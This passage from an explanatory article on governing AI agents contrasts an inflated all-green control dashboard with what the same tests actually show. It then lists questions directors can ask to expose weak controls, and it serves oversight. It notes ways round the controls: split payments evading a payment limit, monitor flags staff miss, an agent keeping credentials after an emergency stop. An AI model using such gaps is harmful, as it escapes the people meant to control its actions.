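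The insurer could have added that it is doing better than most companies. Only 26% of companies in Okta's survey could revoke an agent's access within minutes, and many in ISACA's survey have never held an AI exercise. Such comparisons may help a security chief who is asking for money, but the fraud checks agent is just as hard to stop however other companies perform.

### The same facts, all green

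An executive who wanted approval for the higher limit could build a very different page from the same tests. Here green means 90% or better:

| Control | Rating | Figure on the slide | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ownership | Green | 97% of agents have an owner | Unregistered agents, and owners who have left or don't know they are owners |
| Payment limit | Green | 100% of tests passed | Sales tax and split payments |
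| Data protection | Green | 300 attacks, no files lost | 200 of the attacks were old ones that the engineers had already seen |
| Human approval | Green | 100% of managers trained | Managers approved 27 of 60 bad requests |
| Monitoring | Green | 90% of violations detected | The monitor flagged 45 of 50, but staff recognised only 36 in time |
| Emergency stop | Green | 90% of agents stopped within 15 minutes | One of the 18 agents that stopped could still use its credentials |

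Each figure is accurate for what it measures, and the executive might sincerely believe the page. If the insurer applied the same 90% threshold to verified ownership, rejected requests, timely recognition and complete stops, all four would fall below it.

The page would probably also lead to a worse decision. It lists no exceptions, dates or testers, so the directors would have little reason to delay the higher limit. In January they would have agents that can pay 20,000 dollars at a time and pay the same invoice several times, with no cap on the daily total.

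### Questions a director can ask of any line

Directors don't need to understand language models to find most of these problems. They can ask the questions below about any control, and the second column lists answers that should prompt a follow-up question.

| Question | An answer to follow up |
|---|---|
| What is this a percentage of? | "All our agents", when nobody knows how many are running |
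| How bad could the true figure be? | "We haven't had a failure" |
| Who ran the test, and who chose the cases? | "The team that built the control" |
| What has changed since then? | "Nothing significant", without a list of versions |
| Which agents failed, and what can they do? | "Only a handful" |
| How would you get around this control? | "You can't" |
| When did it last fail, and who noticed? | "It never has" |
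| What would you want us to do if this figure were half as good? | "Keep an eye on it" |
| What did you leave off this page? | "Nothing important" |

OpenAI suggests another for any consequential action, which is under whose authority the agent did the work. "It had valid credentials" doesn't answer that.

A director can't find every weak line with a single question. Asking "What is this a percentage of?" quickly brings the 97% figure down to 62%, but it doesn't reveal the gap in the payment limit, because staff can truthfully answer "single payments above the limit". The question about getting around the control is most likely to bring up split payments, especially if the director asks the auditor who tried them.

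"We don't know" is an acceptable answer the first time, if staff also say when they will find out. If they give the same answer next quarter, the board should treat the control as untested and keep the claims limit where it is.
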